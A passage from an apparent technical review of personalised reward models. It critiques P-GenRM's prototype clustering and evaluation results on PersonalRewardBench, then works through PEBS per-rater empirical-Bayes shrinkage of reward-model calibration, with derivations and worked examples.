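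These clusters contain descriptions, and a rater has a different description for each prompt, so the same person can fall into one cluster when asking for music and another when asking about moral responsibility. The PRISM figures fit this reading, since its 50 clusters hold about 7,700 samples from an evaluation set of 720 raters. The clusters average 154.8 samples each and range from 18 to 930.

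K-means groups descriptions by content, which may not match the raters' choices. Two raters who both "want clear, balanced answers" would be in the same cluster even if they disagreed about which answers were balanced. Zhang and colleagues therefore refine the cluster centres by training each one to predict choices. For every sample in cluster $j$, the procedure uses the current prompt $q$, the chosen response $y^+$, the rejected response $y^-$ and a random selection of the rater's past choices, all as embeddings of length $d$.

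It first turns each past choice $\tau$ into a single vector:

$$o_\tau = \sigma\big(W\,[\,q_\tau\,;\,y_\tau^+ - y_\tau^-\,]\big).$$

The difference $y_\tau^+ - y_\tau^-$ points from the response the rater rejected to the one they chose. The square brackets join this difference to the prompt, $W$ is a learned matrix, and $\sigma$ squashes each entry of the result. The vector $o_\tau$ encodes both what the rater asked and the direction of their preference.

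An attention step then decides how much each past choice should count:

$$v = \sum_\tau a_\tau\,o_\tau, \qquad a_\tau = \operatorname{softmax}_\tau\!\left(\frac{o_\tau^\top q}{\sqrt d} + \rho\,\frac{o_\tau^\top p_j}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

The first term in the brackets is large when the past choice is relevant to the current prompt, and the second is large when the past choice fits the prototype $p_j$. The constant $\rho$ sets the balance between them, and dividing by $\sqrt d$ keeps the values moderate. The softmax function converts the results to positive weights that sum to 1. For example, three past choices with values of 2, 1 and 0 would get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

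Next, the procedure adjusts the prototype to the prompt and to the rater's record:

$$z = p_j + \lambda_a W_a\,q + \lambda_s W_s\,v.$$

The learned matrices $W_a$ and $W_s$ translate the prompt and the summary of past choices into adjustments, and the constants $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_s$ control how large those adjustments are. The result $z$ should be able to tell the chosen response from the rejected one, and the pairwise loss measures how well it does so:

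$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(z^\top y^+ - z^\top y^-\big).$$

This is the negative log-likelihood of the rater's choice under the Bradley-Terry formula, with $z^\top y$ as the reward. The vector $z$ acts as the rater's personal weights on shared features, much like the weights in reward factorization, but here the features are the entries of a text embedding.

The full loss adds two regularizers, which are penalties that restrain the prototype's movement:

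$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} + \lambda_{\text{cent}}\,\lVert p_j - \mu_j\rVert^2 + \lambda_{\text{tr}}\,\lVert p_j - p_j^{\text{old}}\rVert^2.$$

The first penalty grows as the prototype moves away from $\mu_j$, the average of its cluster. Without it, a prototype could become good at predicting choices but no longer resemble the descriptions it represents. The second penalty grows with the distance from the prototype's previous position $p_j^{\text{old}}$, which keeps each update small. Training shifts each prototype to reduce the loss over the samples in its cluster, and the procedure then reassigns every sample to its nearest prototype.

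Refinement moves the centres but not the embeddings of the descriptions. The scoring procedure that Zhang and colleagues describe uses only the prototypes and their membership lists, not the matrices or the vector $z$. This training can therefore change a score only by changing which descriptions share a cluster.

### Why 50 prototypes

Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the description embeddings different numbers of directions captured. Each direction beyond about the 50th added little, so they used 50 prototypes.

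The number of directions is only a rough guide to the number of clusters, because descriptions that vary in a single direction could still form any number of clusters. A direct test with 0, 25, 50, 100 and 125 prototypes is better evidence. Accuracy was highest at 50, but the result for 100 was within one standard error on both test sets, so the exact number doesn't seem to matter much.

They also argue that more prototypes would considerably increase the compute needed for inference, which is hard to reconcile with the procedure. If 7,700 descriptions are split equally among 50 prototypes, finding similar raters takes 50 comparisons with the prototypes and about 154 within the chosen cluster, or 204 in total. With 100 prototypes, the total would be 177. Either number of comparisons takes negligible compute compared with generating one evaluation chain.

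### Scoring with the help of similar raters

When a new prompt arrives, P-GenRM embeds the rater's preference description, finds the nearest prototype, and picks the $n$ most similar raters from that prototype's cluster. It then produces two sets of evaluations.

For individual-level scaling, written Ind-$m$, P-GenRM samples $m$ evaluation chains from the rater's own past choices and averages their scores, so that the result depends less on any one guess about the rater. But all $m$ chains start from the same three choices, so sampling more chains won't help if those choices are unrepresentative.

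Prototype-level scaling, written Pro-$n$, adds evaluations based on $n$ similar raters. For each of them, P-GenRM evaluates the same two responses using that person's past choices and preference description in place of the original rater's. Zhang and colleagues took the idea from collaborative filtering, in which a recommender system predicts how someone will rate a film from the ratings that people with similar tastes gave it. P-GenRM has no such ratings for new responses, so it has to predict what the similar raters would think of them, and any bias the model has in judging responses can affect these evaluations as well as those for the original rater.

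The final score of response $y$ is

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x=1}^{m} s_x(y) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{w=1}^{n} s^{(w)}(y),$$

where $s_x(y)$ is the total from the $x$-th chain for the rater and $s^{(w)}(y)$ is the total from the chain for similar rater $w$. Continuing the music example with invented totals, $m = 4$ and $n = 2$:

| | Song list | General advice |
|---|---|---|
| Four chains for the rater | 7.7, 7.1, 8.0, 7.2 | 7.2, 7.3, 6.6, 6.9 |
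| Average | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Two chains for similar raters | 6.0, 6.4 | 7.4, 6.8 |
| Average | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| **Final score** | **13.7** | **14.1** |

The general advice wins, even though the rater's own chains favour the song list by half a point. An ordinary average over all six chains would have favoured the song list, by 7.07 to 7.03.

The two calculations disagree because the formula adds two averages, so the similar raters together count as much as the rater, whatever $n$ is. In the setting Ind-16, Pro-8, each similar rater's chain has twice the weight of each of the rater's own chains. With $n = 1$, one other person would count as much as all 16 of the rater's chains combined. Raising $n$ spreads the same group weight over more people, and the people it adds are less and less like the rater.

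The rater's own chains and the similar raters' scores have equal weight but don't always have equal influence. If the similar raters disagree with each other, their average scores for the two responses will be close together, and the rater's own chains will determine the result. The similar raters can reverse that result only when their average scores favour the other response by a larger margin, as in the table.

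Statisticians would more usually make the weight depend on how much is known about the rater, so that someone with hundreds of past choices relied less on other people than a newcomer did. A fixed weight of one half is easier to defend here because P-GenRM uses three past choices for everybody. However, a rater with a long history therefore gets no benefit from it in either the description or the weighting.

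P-GenRM assigns each description to one prototype, mainly to narrow the search for similar raters. The prototypes don't appear in the formula, whereas in PAL a rater is a weighted mixture of prototypes, and that mixture directly determines the reward. For a description well inside its cluster, searching all the descriptions would probably find much the same raters. The prototype makes a difference near the edge of a cluster, where the search may miss some of the closest matches because they belong to another cluster.

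The search also depends on the quality of the description. If Bo's three past choices didn't involve advice, his description won't mention gentleness, and P-GenRM may match him with raters who prefer bluntness.

Raj calls the method "test-time prototype clustering", but Zhang and colleagues do the clustering beforehand and only the assignment step at test time. Raj also describes the P-GenRM entry in his comparison as prototype clustering followed by a straight-line fit for each prototype. The published method fits no such lines and gets its scores from written evaluations, so his entry may be a different method under the same name.

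## How much do prototypes improve the prediction of choices?

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, P-GenRM predicts raters' choices more accurately than a pooled model. Most of the improvement comes from its training and from averaging several evaluations for the same rater. Using similar raters, found through the prototypes, adds one or two points of pair accuracy at best, and using too many makes the predictions worse.

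### A test set of divisive choices

These results all come from PersonalRewardBench, which Ryan and colleagues built for *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. Part of the benchmark comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models and pick the better one. The rest comes from PRISM. Ryan and colleagues turned its scores into pairs and dropped any pair with nearly equal scores.

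Ryan and colleagues then kept only the choices that seemed to depend on personal taste. They required at least five pairs from each rater. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove prompts whose answers didn't depend on taste, such as a request to sort a list of numbers, and its labels matched hand labels 83% of the time. Five language models then judged each remaining pair, and the researchers discarded the pairs on which all five agreed, because these choices were either too obvious or probably mistakes by the rater. This left 1,338 pairs from 131 users out of Chatbot Arena's 33,000 pairs from 13,383 users. PRISM supplied 16,705 pairs from 720 participants.

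Because the last filter removes easy pairs, an accuracy of 65% here doesn't mean a model would get 35% of ordinary choices wrong. The filter also lowers the scores of prompted language models more than those of fine-tuned ones, because it keeps the pairs on which prompted models disagree. OpenAI's o3, given no information about the rater, scored 56.34% on the benchmark's PRISM pairs, compared with 62.42% on Zhang and colleagues' 15% sample of PRISM. That gap would make sense if the sample came from unfiltered data.

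Half the raters are reserved for testing. For each of them, a model may learn from the earliest 70% of the rater's choices and must predict the last 30%. The median Chatbot Arena user has seven pairs, which leaves about five to learn from and two to predict.

The Chatbot Arena test apparently has only 284 pairs, from 89 people, because the accuracies Ryan and colleagues report for their fine-tuned models are all multiples of 1/284. With so few pairs, a model that is right 70% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere between 65% and 75%. The PRISM test has roughly 3,000 pairs, judging by the width of their confidence intervals, so its results are more reliable.

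### Accuracy of the 8B models

Zhang and colleagues trained P-GenRM and its competitors on Llama 3.1 8B. The competitors included VPL, PAL, SynthesizeMe and Group Preference Optimization (GPO), in which a small network predicts a rater's choices from embeddings of earlier ones. The table gives pair accuracy with standard errors over five runs.

| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley-Terry model | 67.21% ± 2.07 | 63.27% ± 0.62 |
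| GPO | 57.87% ± 2.20 | 57.29% ± 1.06 |
| VPL | 58.12% ± 2.64 | 58.25% ± 0.68 |
| PAL | 57.31% ± 2.49 | 56.74% ± 1.18 |
| SynthesizeMe with a fine-tuned reward model | 69.78% ± 1.98 | 62.84% ± 0.85 |
| P-GenRM, one evaluation | 72.68% ± 1.85 | 65.32% ± 0.56 |
| P-GenRM, Ind-16 and Pro-8 | 75.92% ± 1.70 | 68.06% ± 0.69 |

With a single evaluation, P-GenRM beats the pooled model by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.1 on PRISM. With 70B models, it leads by 2.3 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.8 on PRISM. The PRISM lead is about two and a half times its standard error at both model sizes, but the 70B lead on Chatbot Arena is smaller than its standard error. Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of 2.31% in their abstract, which matches P-GenRM's lead over the SynthesizeMe combination, averaged across both datasets and both model sizes.

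It isn't clear that every test rater was new to P-GenRM. Zhang and colleagues say their evaluation sets include data from all 131 and 720 users, but the benchmark reserves only 89 and 378 for testing. Their breakdown of the PRISM results by prototype also covers about 7,700 samples, more than twice as many pairs as Ryan and colleagues seem to have used. Zhang and colleagues may have been describing the whole benchmark. But if some raters appeared in both training and testing, the scores partly measure how well P-GenRM predicts new choices by raters from the training data, which is easier than predicting the choices of new raters.

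### Why earlier personalised models lose to the pooled one

GPO, VPL and PAL all score 5 to 10 points below a model that ignores who the rater is, even though PAL did well on raters who were clearly divided over summary length. Real raters agree on a lot, and a model trained on everyone's choices together can learn what they agree on.

Ryan and colleagues' pooled model also had far more choices to learn from, because they trained it on unfiltered data, with 23,025 training examples from Chatbot Arena and 43,532 from PRISM. These included the test raters' earlier choices, without their names. A personalised model needs several choices from each person, so GPO, VPL and PAL had to learn from the filtered data, where Chatbot Arena has 23 training users with about ten pairs each. Zhang and colleagues also trained their pooled model on unfiltered data.

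The original benchmark also put PAL at a disadvantage. Ryan and colleagues gave it two prototypes and kept its language model frozen, while they adapted the pooled model's language model to the data. Two prototypes may suit a population that splits over summary length, but they can represent very little of the variation among hundreds of people with mixed tastes.

For these reasons, the low scores are weak evidence against rater vectors or mixtures of prototypes. They do show that a developer with many anonymous choices but only a few per rater should try a pooled model first. Comparing the methods themselves would require training the pooled model on the same filtered choices as the other models.

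In SynthesizeMe, Ryan and colleagues made a closer comparison by adding personas and example choices to the pooled model's own training data. With the 8B model, accuracy rose from 68.31% to 69.72% on Chatbot Arena but fell from 64.29% to 62.74% on PRISM. Zhang and colleagues also found a gain on Chatbot Arena (2.6 points) and a loss on PRISM (0.4 points). A written persona seems to add little to a well-trained pooled model, though this isn't a full test because many training examples had no persona, as the rater had supplied too few choices.

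Much of what fine-tuned models learn may be about the website their data came from rather than the individual rater. *P-CHECK* (Seo and Lee, 2026) trained models on PRISM and tested them on Chatbot Arena. The SynthesizeMe combination reached 56.42% there, 13 points below the version that Ryan and colleagues had trained on Chatbot Arena data. In Ryan and colleagues' own tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted with no information about the rater, scored 68.13% on Chatbot Arena, about the same as their pooled 8B model, but only 56.51% on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues suspect Google may have trained Gemini on the public Chatbot Arena data.

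### Similar raters or more samples?

Zhang and colleagues tried nine combinations of the rater's own evaluations (Ind) and evaluations based on similar raters (Pro) with the 8B model.

| Own evaluations | Similar raters | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 72.68% ± 1.85 | 65.32% ± 0.56 |
| 8 | 0 | 73.61% ± 1.54 | 65.79% ± 0.68 |
| 4 | 4 | 73.66% ± 1.39 | 66.20% ± 0.75 |
| 8 | 4 | 74.30% ± 1.60 | 67.54% ± 0.58 |
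| 16 | 0 | 73.87% ± 1.69 | 66.66% ± 0.82 |
| 8 | 8 | 74.89% ± 1.75 | 67.44% ± 0.84 |
| 16 | 8 | 75.92% ± 1.70 | 68.06% ± 0.69 |
| 32 | 0 | 75.59% ± 1.64 | 67.65% ± 0.66 |
| 16 | 16 | 72.59% ± 1.61 | 64.61% ± 0.72 |
| 0 | 8 | 66.90% ± 1.54 | 57.65% ± 0.86 |

Zhang and colleagues credit scaling with an average gain of 2.99 points, which is the gain of the best mix (Ind-16, Pro-8) over a single evaluation. Ind-32, which uses nobody else's preferences, gains 2.62 points, and the 0.37-point difference is well within the standard errors. On Chatbot Arena, the best mix leads Ind-32 by 0.33 points, or about one pair if the test set has 284 pairs. The comparison also favours the best mix because it was picked as the best of nine, apparently on the same data used to score it.

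Holding the total number of evaluations fixed gives a fairer test of how much similar raters help. With eight evaluations in total, replacing half of the rater's own with similar raters' changes accuracy by 0.05 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.41 on PRISM. The same replacement raises accuracy by 1.02 and 0.78 points with 16 evaluations, but lowers it by 3.00 and 3.04 points with 32. The gains are all smaller than their standard errors, and the loss on PRISM is about three times its standard error.

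Ind-32 may have scored well by chance, which would make the similar raters look less useful than they are. Averaging normally helps most at the start. If the evaluations vary independently, going from one to eight removes 87.5% of the random variance in the average, and going from eight to 32 removes another 9.4%. Yet on PRISM the first increase gained 0.47 points and the second gained 1.86. Compared with Ind-16, adding eight similar raters gains 2.05 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.40 on PRISM. So a small benefit from similar raters is plausible, but these runs can't establish it. They do suggest that a developer could get about the same accuracy from 24 evaluations as from 32 by including a few similar raters.

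With 16 similar raters, accuracy falls below that of a single evaluation on both datasets. This is harder to explain, because the eight nearest raters still make up half of the group and going from four to eight had changed little. Zhang and colleagues take the drop as a sign that preferences are highly specific to the user. P-GenRM always gives similar raters half the weight, which probably adds to the drop. Giving them less weight when they match the user less closely might avoid this.

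### Evidence that the rater's own record matters

Prototypes give disappointing results in the row with no evaluations of the rater's own. P-GenRM reaches 66.90% and 57.65% with eight evaluations based on similar raters, compared with 73.61% and 65.79% with eight based on the rater's own choices. On PRISM, it does worse with similar raters' records than a pooled model does with no record. The 7 to 8 points gained from the rater's own record are encouraging for P-GenRM, though. Only the record differs between the two conditions, so P-GenRM has learned more than what people on these two sites generally like.

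Part of this advantage could come from the topic of the conversation. Zhang and colleagues define a rater's history as all of their earlier turns, which may include turns from the same conversation as the test pair. Someone who has just preferred a cautious answer about immigration will probably prefer another one two messages later, whatever their general tastes. Withholding whole conversations would show how much of the 7 to 8 point advantage carries over to new subjects.

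A weak source of evidence can improve a stronger one if the two make errors on different pairs, so adding similar raters can help even though they predict poorly alone. Anything else that varied the model's input could help in the same way. The rater's own evaluations all use the same three past choices, whereas each similar rater adds three new ones. Two more experiments would show whether the benefit comes from similarity or from variety. One would replace the similar raters with random raters. The other would draw three different past choices from the rater's own history for each evaluation, which might give the same variety without using other raters.

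### How many prototypes?

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of prototypes, using eight own evaluations and four similar raters throughout.

| Prototypes | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.68% | 65.32% |
| 25 | 73.23% | 66.29% |
| 50 | 74.30% | 67.54% |
| 100 | 73.69% | 67.28% |
| 125 | 73.45% | 67.19% |

With zero prototypes, P-GenRM's reported scores are identical to those for a single evaluation, down to the standard errors. It had no similar raters to draw on, but it could still have averaged eight of the rater's own evaluations. This method, Ind-8, scored 73.61% and 65.79%. The P-GenRM paper concludes that prototypes are valuable because accuracy "improves substantially" between 0 and 50 of them, but this compares prototypes with a single evaluation rather than with Ind-8.

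Compared with Ind-8, using similar raters adds 0.69 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.75 on PRISM at 50 prototypes, instead of the 1.62 and 2.22 that the table suggests. The PRISM gain is about twice its standard error, which makes it the best evidence that similar raters help, apart from results in settings that Zhang and colleagues picked for scoring highest. The Chatbot Arena gain is indistinguishable from zero, and with 25 prototypes P-GenRM scores slightly lower than Ind-8 on that dataset.

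This still doesn't isolate the effect of the clustering, because Zhang and colleagues didn't compare it with a direct search of all the descriptions, which might have found equally useful raters.

### Where most of the accuracy comes from

Training makes a much larger difference than scaling. With supervised training alone, P-GenRM reaches 66.76% on Chatbot Arena and 57.08% on PRISM. Reinforcement learning raises the scores to 71.07% and 63.82%, and the final stage, with more hard pairs, raises them to 72.68% and 65.32%. If reinforcement learning rewards only the correct choice and not the quality of the reasoning, the scores before the final stage are about one point lower, at 70.22% and 62.70%.

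The ablation's lowest baseline has the same kind of problem as the prototype test. Zhang and colleagues compare supervised training with an untrained Llama given no information about the rater, which scores 56.37% on Chatbot Arena and 52.04% on PRISM. Against this baseline, supervised training appears to add 10 points on Chatbot Arena and 5 on PRISM. However, the untrained model reaches 62.20% and 58.33% when its prompt includes information about the rater and asks for a persona and criteria. Compared with those scores, supervised training gains 4.6 points on Chatbot Arena and loses 1.3 on PRISM. This comparison is also imperfect, because the prompt has a place for the rater's stated criteria, which the trained model may have had to infer.

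On PRISM, P-GenRM outperforms the pooled model only with reinforcement learning. Like ordinary reward-model training, that stage learns from which response a person chose, so some of its gain probably reflects tastes that most raters share. One could measure how much by training a second copy without any rater history. Ma and colleagues ran paired experiments of this kind on other methods, including GPO and SynthesizeMe, changing only whether the model received a persona.

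### Reviews, replications and a later system

The 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted P-GenRM for an oral presentation, but the paper's final review scores don't show whether the team's replies resolved the reviewers' doubts. According to ICLR's retrospective, someone released the identities of authors and reviewers for many submissions during the discussion period, and some reviewers then felt pressure to change their scores. The organisers froze the discussion and reset every score to its value before the authors had replied. Reviewers also rarely rerun experiments, and no group outside the original team appears to have published a replication, although Zhang and colleagues have released their code.

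Seo and Lee's system, P-Check, uses the same two datasets. A small model reads the new prompt and a summary of the rater, and writes a checklist before it receives any response. A language model then scores each response against the checklist. Unlike P-GenRM, P-Check therefore can't choose criteria to suit a response it already rates highly.

Seo and Lee report that P-Check beats existing personalised reward models on both datasets and on a third. Among fine-tuned models, they compare it only with GPO, VPL, PAL and SynthesizeMe, so their results don't show whether it is better than P-GenRM. The comparison also isn't an independent check of the earlier results. For the 8B models on PRISM, all four scores match those of Ryan and colleagues to two decimal places, which suggests that Seo and Lee copied them.

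Seo and Lee's preliminary experiment is more informative about why this task is hard. For 100 raters from PersonalRewardBench, they gave language models the rater's history and two checklists, one justifying the response the rater chose and one justifying the rejected response. The models picked the right checklist 50.4% to 53.2% of the time, barely better than chance. When Seo and Lee supplied a correct checklist, based on other choices the rater had made on the same prompt, accuracy in predicting choices rose from 52–57% to 81–87%. A real system would not have that information, but the result suggests that language models can apply a person's criteria fairly well once they know them, and that most of their errors come from failing to infer those criteria from a handful of past choices.

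## How does calibrating each rater after the fact work?

PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage) corrects only for how each rater uses the scale, whereas P-GenRM is meant to infer what the rater wants. For each rater, PEBS fits a straight line from a finished reward model's rewards to the rater's scores, then pulls that line part of the way towards the population's line. The pull is stronger for raters who have given fewer ratings. Each rater ends up with a slope and an offset, and the reward model doesn't change.

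### A line for each rater

Raj first trained one scalar reward model for all participants by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model from Alibaba, on 21,474 pairs of PRISM responses from 1,113 participants. The model received no information about which participant made each choice. Its pair accuracy on the 278 held-out participants was 64.0%.

The next step is a regression for each rater:

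$$s_{ji} = \alpha_j\, r_{ji} + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ji}.$$

Here $s_{ji}$ is the score that rater $j$ gave to response $i$, and $r_{ji}$ is the reward model's output for that response. The slope $\alpha_j$ is the number of points the rater adds for each extra unit of reward, and $\beta_j$ is the offset. The residual $\varepsilon_{ji}$ contains everything the line misses, such as a passing mood or a taste that the reward model doesn't capture. Ordinary least squares finds the slope and offset that minimize the sum of squared residuals. Raj fits these lines for the 1,394 PRISM raters with at least six scores; the most active rater has 144.

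A line through six points can be a long way from the rater's true line. Its sampling variance, written $V$, measures how much the estimate would change if the same person rated another set of responses:

$$V(\hat\alpha_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_j\, v_j}, \qquad V(\hat\beta_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_j}.$$

The hats mark estimates, $n_j$ is the number of ratings by rater $j$, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the residuals, and $v_j$ is the variance of the rewards across the responses that rater $j$ rated. The slope's formula includes $v_j$ because responses with nearly equal rewards give a poor estimate of the slope.

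The formula for the offset is this simple because Raj subtracts each rater's average reward before fitting. Without that step, the offset's sampling variance would double for a rater whose rewards had a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. But the subtraction also turns the offset into the rater's average score, which mixes the rater's strictness with the quality of the responses they happened to see, even where the rewards could help separate the two.

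Most of these 1,394 raters must also have supplied training pairs for the reward model. The model's pair accuracy is 68.3% on the calibration data, about four points higher than on held-back participants, so its rewards probably track these raters' scores more closely than they would track a new rater's. Slopes fitted to these scores may therefore be a little too steep for new raters.

### How much do raters really differ?

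The fitted lines differ from each other more than the true lines do, because each one includes some sampling error. PEBS estimates the true variance of the slopes, $\tau_\alpha^2$, by subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance of the fitted slopes:

$$\hat\tau_\alpha^2 = \max\big(0,\ \operatorname{Var}_j(\hat\alpha_j) - \overline{V(\hat\alpha_j)}\big).$$

PEBS does the same for the offsets, subtracting their average sampling variance from the variance of the fitted offsets to get $\tau_\beta^2$. If the fitted offsets had a variance of 160 and the average sampling variance was 44, the estimate would be 116. When raters barely differ, the subtraction can give a negative number, in which case PEBS sets the variance to zero and gives every rater the population's value.

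On PRISM, Raj estimates a variance of 115.7 for offsets and 26.2 for slopes, which means standard deviations of 10.8 points for offsets and 5.1 points per unit of reward for slopes. As a check, he also estimated both variances by restricted maximum likelihood, a more elaborate method. The results differed by 11.1% for offsets and 3.5% for slopes, too little to change the predictions much.

PEBS also needs a population slope, $\alpha_{\text{pop}}$, which is an average of the raters' fitted slopes, weighted by $1/V$ so that precise estimates count for more.

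### The shrinkage weight

There are now two estimates of each rater's slope: the rater's own, which is noisy, and the population's, which ignores the rater. PEBS blends them:

$$\hat\alpha_j^{\text{shrunk}} = \omega_j\,\hat\alpha_j + (1-\omega_j)\,\alpha_{\text{pop}}.$$

The best weight $\omega_j$ follows from the errors of the two estimates. The rater's own slope has an expected squared error of $V$. The population slope has an expected squared error of $\tau^2$, since that is how far raters typically are from the average. If the two errors are uncorrelated, the blend has an expected squared error of

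$$\omega^2 V + (1-\omega)^2\tau^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\omega V = (1-\omega)\tau^2$, and therefore

$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}.$$

The weight is high when raters differ a lot and low when the rater's own estimate is noisy. A rater with no ratings gets the population line. Offsets use the same formula with their own $\tau^2$ and $V$. Raj shrinks the slope and offset separately, which seems reasonable because their correlation on PRISM is only 0.09.

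The idea goes back to a surprising result by the statistician Charles Stein. In 1956 he proved that when someone estimates three or more unrelated averages, using each measured average as it stands doesn't give the lowest total squared error. In 1961 he and Willard James published a formula that always does better in expectation. Given $k$ measurements $x_1,\dots,x_k$, each with variance $V$, it multiplies every one of them by

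$$1 - \frac{(k-2)V}{\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

Suppose the true values have variance $\tau^2$ around zero. The sum of squares is then about $k(\tau^2+V)$, so with many measurements the multiplier is close to $1 - V/(\tau^2+V)$, which equals $\tau^2/(\tau^2+V)$, the PEBS weight. Bradley Efron and Carl Morris developed this interpretation in the 1970s under the name empirical Bayes, because the formula acts like a Bayesian estimate whose prior comes from the data. Later versions allow a different $V$ for each measurement, as PEBS requires. Shrinkage reduces total error, but it can make the estimate for a particular rater worse.

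Charles Henderson derived the same kind of formula while working on animal breeding, where the amount of data varies a lot between animals. His approach is now standard in mixed models, which combine effects common to everyone with random deviations for each person. The analysis of 0–100 ratings in *PRISM-X* is a simple case, in which each participant has a random offset but no individual slope. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) uses a richer model of how people rate scientific papers, in which each judge has an offset for severity and a separate slope for each of several characteristics of the papers. PEBS has a single characteristic, the reward, and its novelty lies in applying these old statistical methods to the output of a reward model.

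The derivation of the weight doesn't assume normal distributions. Walters points out in *Empirical Bayes Methods* that linear shrinkage has the lowest mean squared error of any linear predictor even if the true values aren't normally distributed. A non-linear rule could still do better, for instance by shrinking extreme raters less.

### A worked example from PRISM

With Raj's residual standard deviation of 23.5, the offset of a rater with six ratings has a sampling variance of $23.5^2/6 = 92.0$, so the offset weight is $115.7/(115.7+92.0) = 0.56$. Suppose this rater saw responses of average quality and scored them an average of 15 points above prediction. PEBS raises the rater's predicted scores by 8.4 points and treats the other 6.6 as noise.

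The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of ratings. The slope weights assume that the rater's rewards have a variance of 1.

| Ratings | Offset weight | Correction for a 15-point gap | Slope weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.56 | 8.4 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 12.1 | 0.49 |
| 46 (PRISM average) | 0.91 | 13.6 | 0.69 |
| 144 | 0.97 | 14.5 | 0.87 |

After six ratings, the rater's own average is typically 9.6 points from their true offset, the population average is 10.8 points away, and a blend of the two is 7.2 points away. Blending helps less after 20 ratings, when the rater's own average is 5.3 points away and the blend is 4.7 points away.

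Suppose the population line predicts 60 for a response of average reward and adds 8 points for each extra unit of reward, while the rater's own fitted line predicts 75 and adds 18. For a response one unit above average, the population line predicts 68 and the rater's own line predicts 93. PEBS predicts 78.6 if the rater has six ratings and 85.0 if they have 20.

The assumed reward variance of 1 is roughly in line with Raj's figures. He puts the slope's sampling variance at up to about four times its true variance, and the ratio is 3.5 for a rater with six ratings and a reward variance of 1. But reward variance can differ a lot between raters. If the six responses someone rated had similar rewards, with a variance of 0.25, their slope weight would be 0.07 and PEBS would make almost no use of their own slope.

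The figure of 23.5 may also be slightly too high for the formula for $V$, which requires only the noise in each person's ratings. Raj describes the figure as the residual standard deviation around the population line, which would also include differences between raters. If the noise alone were 21 points, the offset weight at six ratings would be 0.61 instead of 0.56, so PEBS may shrink somewhat more than it should.

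### Why the ranking can't change

Take two responses to the same prompt with rewards $r$ and $r'$, where $r$ is larger. After calibration, the difference between their predicted scores for rater $j$ is

$$(\alpha_j r + \beta_j) - (\alpha_j r' + \beta_j) = \alpha_j\,(r - r').$$

If the slope is positive, this difference is positive too, so the response with the higher reward still has the higher predicted score. The same is true of every pair in a longer list, so best-of-N sampling still returns the same answer. Pair accuracy must therefore be the same with PEBS as with the population line.

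The proof requires positive slopes, but PEBS doesn't enforce them. One of the 1,394 PRISM raters got a slope of −0.33, which reverses all the predicted preferences for that person. Raj reports a pair accuracy of 68.34% both with and without PEBS and concludes that the ranking result holds exactly on this data. The equal figures only show that any change was too small to affect the second decimal place.

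Negative slopes are rare partly because of shrinkage. In the example above, a rater with six ratings and a fitted slope of −20 would get a shrunk slope of about 1.8. This is probably a good thing, because very few people would really want the opposite of the usual ranking on every prompt. Bo, who shares the common ranking on some prompts and reverses it on others, gets a shallow positive slope, so PEBS still recommends the blunt advice he dislikes.

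A mixed model with several slopes per rater, like the one for scientific papers, could change the ranking of responses. If the reward model gave separate scores for qualities such as accuracy and gentleness, two raters with different slopes for those scores could prefer different responses. This would be equivalent to using reward factorization's personal feature weights with shrinkage added.

Calibration can be useful even when a model already ranks responses correctly. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of a worker who scores five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and an automated judge that ranks them in the same order but scores them 1 to 5. If 7 or more means acceptable, the worker accepts three summaries and the judge accepts none. A linear correction, adding 4 to each of the judge's scores, fixes this completely. Per-rater calibration is also useful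 when a system has to decide whether the best available response is good enough for a particular person or whether to try again.

### What the offset can and can't affect

The offset $\beta_j$ drops out of the difference in the equation above. An offset that is the same for every response can't affect a comparison between responses, a point that *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also makes about automated judges. The Bradley-Terry probability computed from calibrated scores is therefore

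$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\alpha_j\,(r-r')}{T}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function and the constant $T$ converts points into the units of the formula. Some such constant is necessary, because otherwise a 10-point difference would mean a probability of 99.995%. The rater's slope affects this probability and the offset doesn't, although offsets account for most of the RMSE reduction that Raj measures.

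This is hard to reconcile with Raj's explanation of his likelihood results. He reports that PEBS improves the average negative log-likelihood of held-out pairs, but the median change is close to zero. He attributes the gain to a minority of raters with atypical $\beta_j$ on hard pairs. If he computed the likelihood from calibrated differences between two responses for the same rater, atypical offsets can't have caused any of the gain.

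They could still be a marker for something else. Someone whose scores are all near 100 or all near zero has little room to spread them, and so would have an unusual offset and a shallow slope. This fits the low correlation of 0.09, because the slope would fall at both ends of the offset range. It is also possible that Raj computed the likelihood in some other way, or that $\beta_j$ is a slip for $\alpha_j$.

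Slopes alone could produce the concentrated gain. In the earlier example with three choices, halving the reward differences made the two correct predictions slightly worse, and the average improved only because the one confident mistake was penalized less. An easy check is to recompute the likelihood with every offset set to zero, which should give an identical result. If it doesn't, the calculation uses something other than within-rater differences.

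### The oracle inequality

PEBS has to estimate $\tau^2$ from the data, and a bad estimate would give every rater the wrong weight. Raj bounds the damage with an oracle inequality, which compares a practical method with an ideal version that knows something the practical one has to estimate. Here the ideal version knows the true variance of the slopes. If $R_{\text{oracle}}$ is its average squared error across $J$ raters and $R_{\text{EB}}$ is the error with an estimated variance, then for $J \ge 4$

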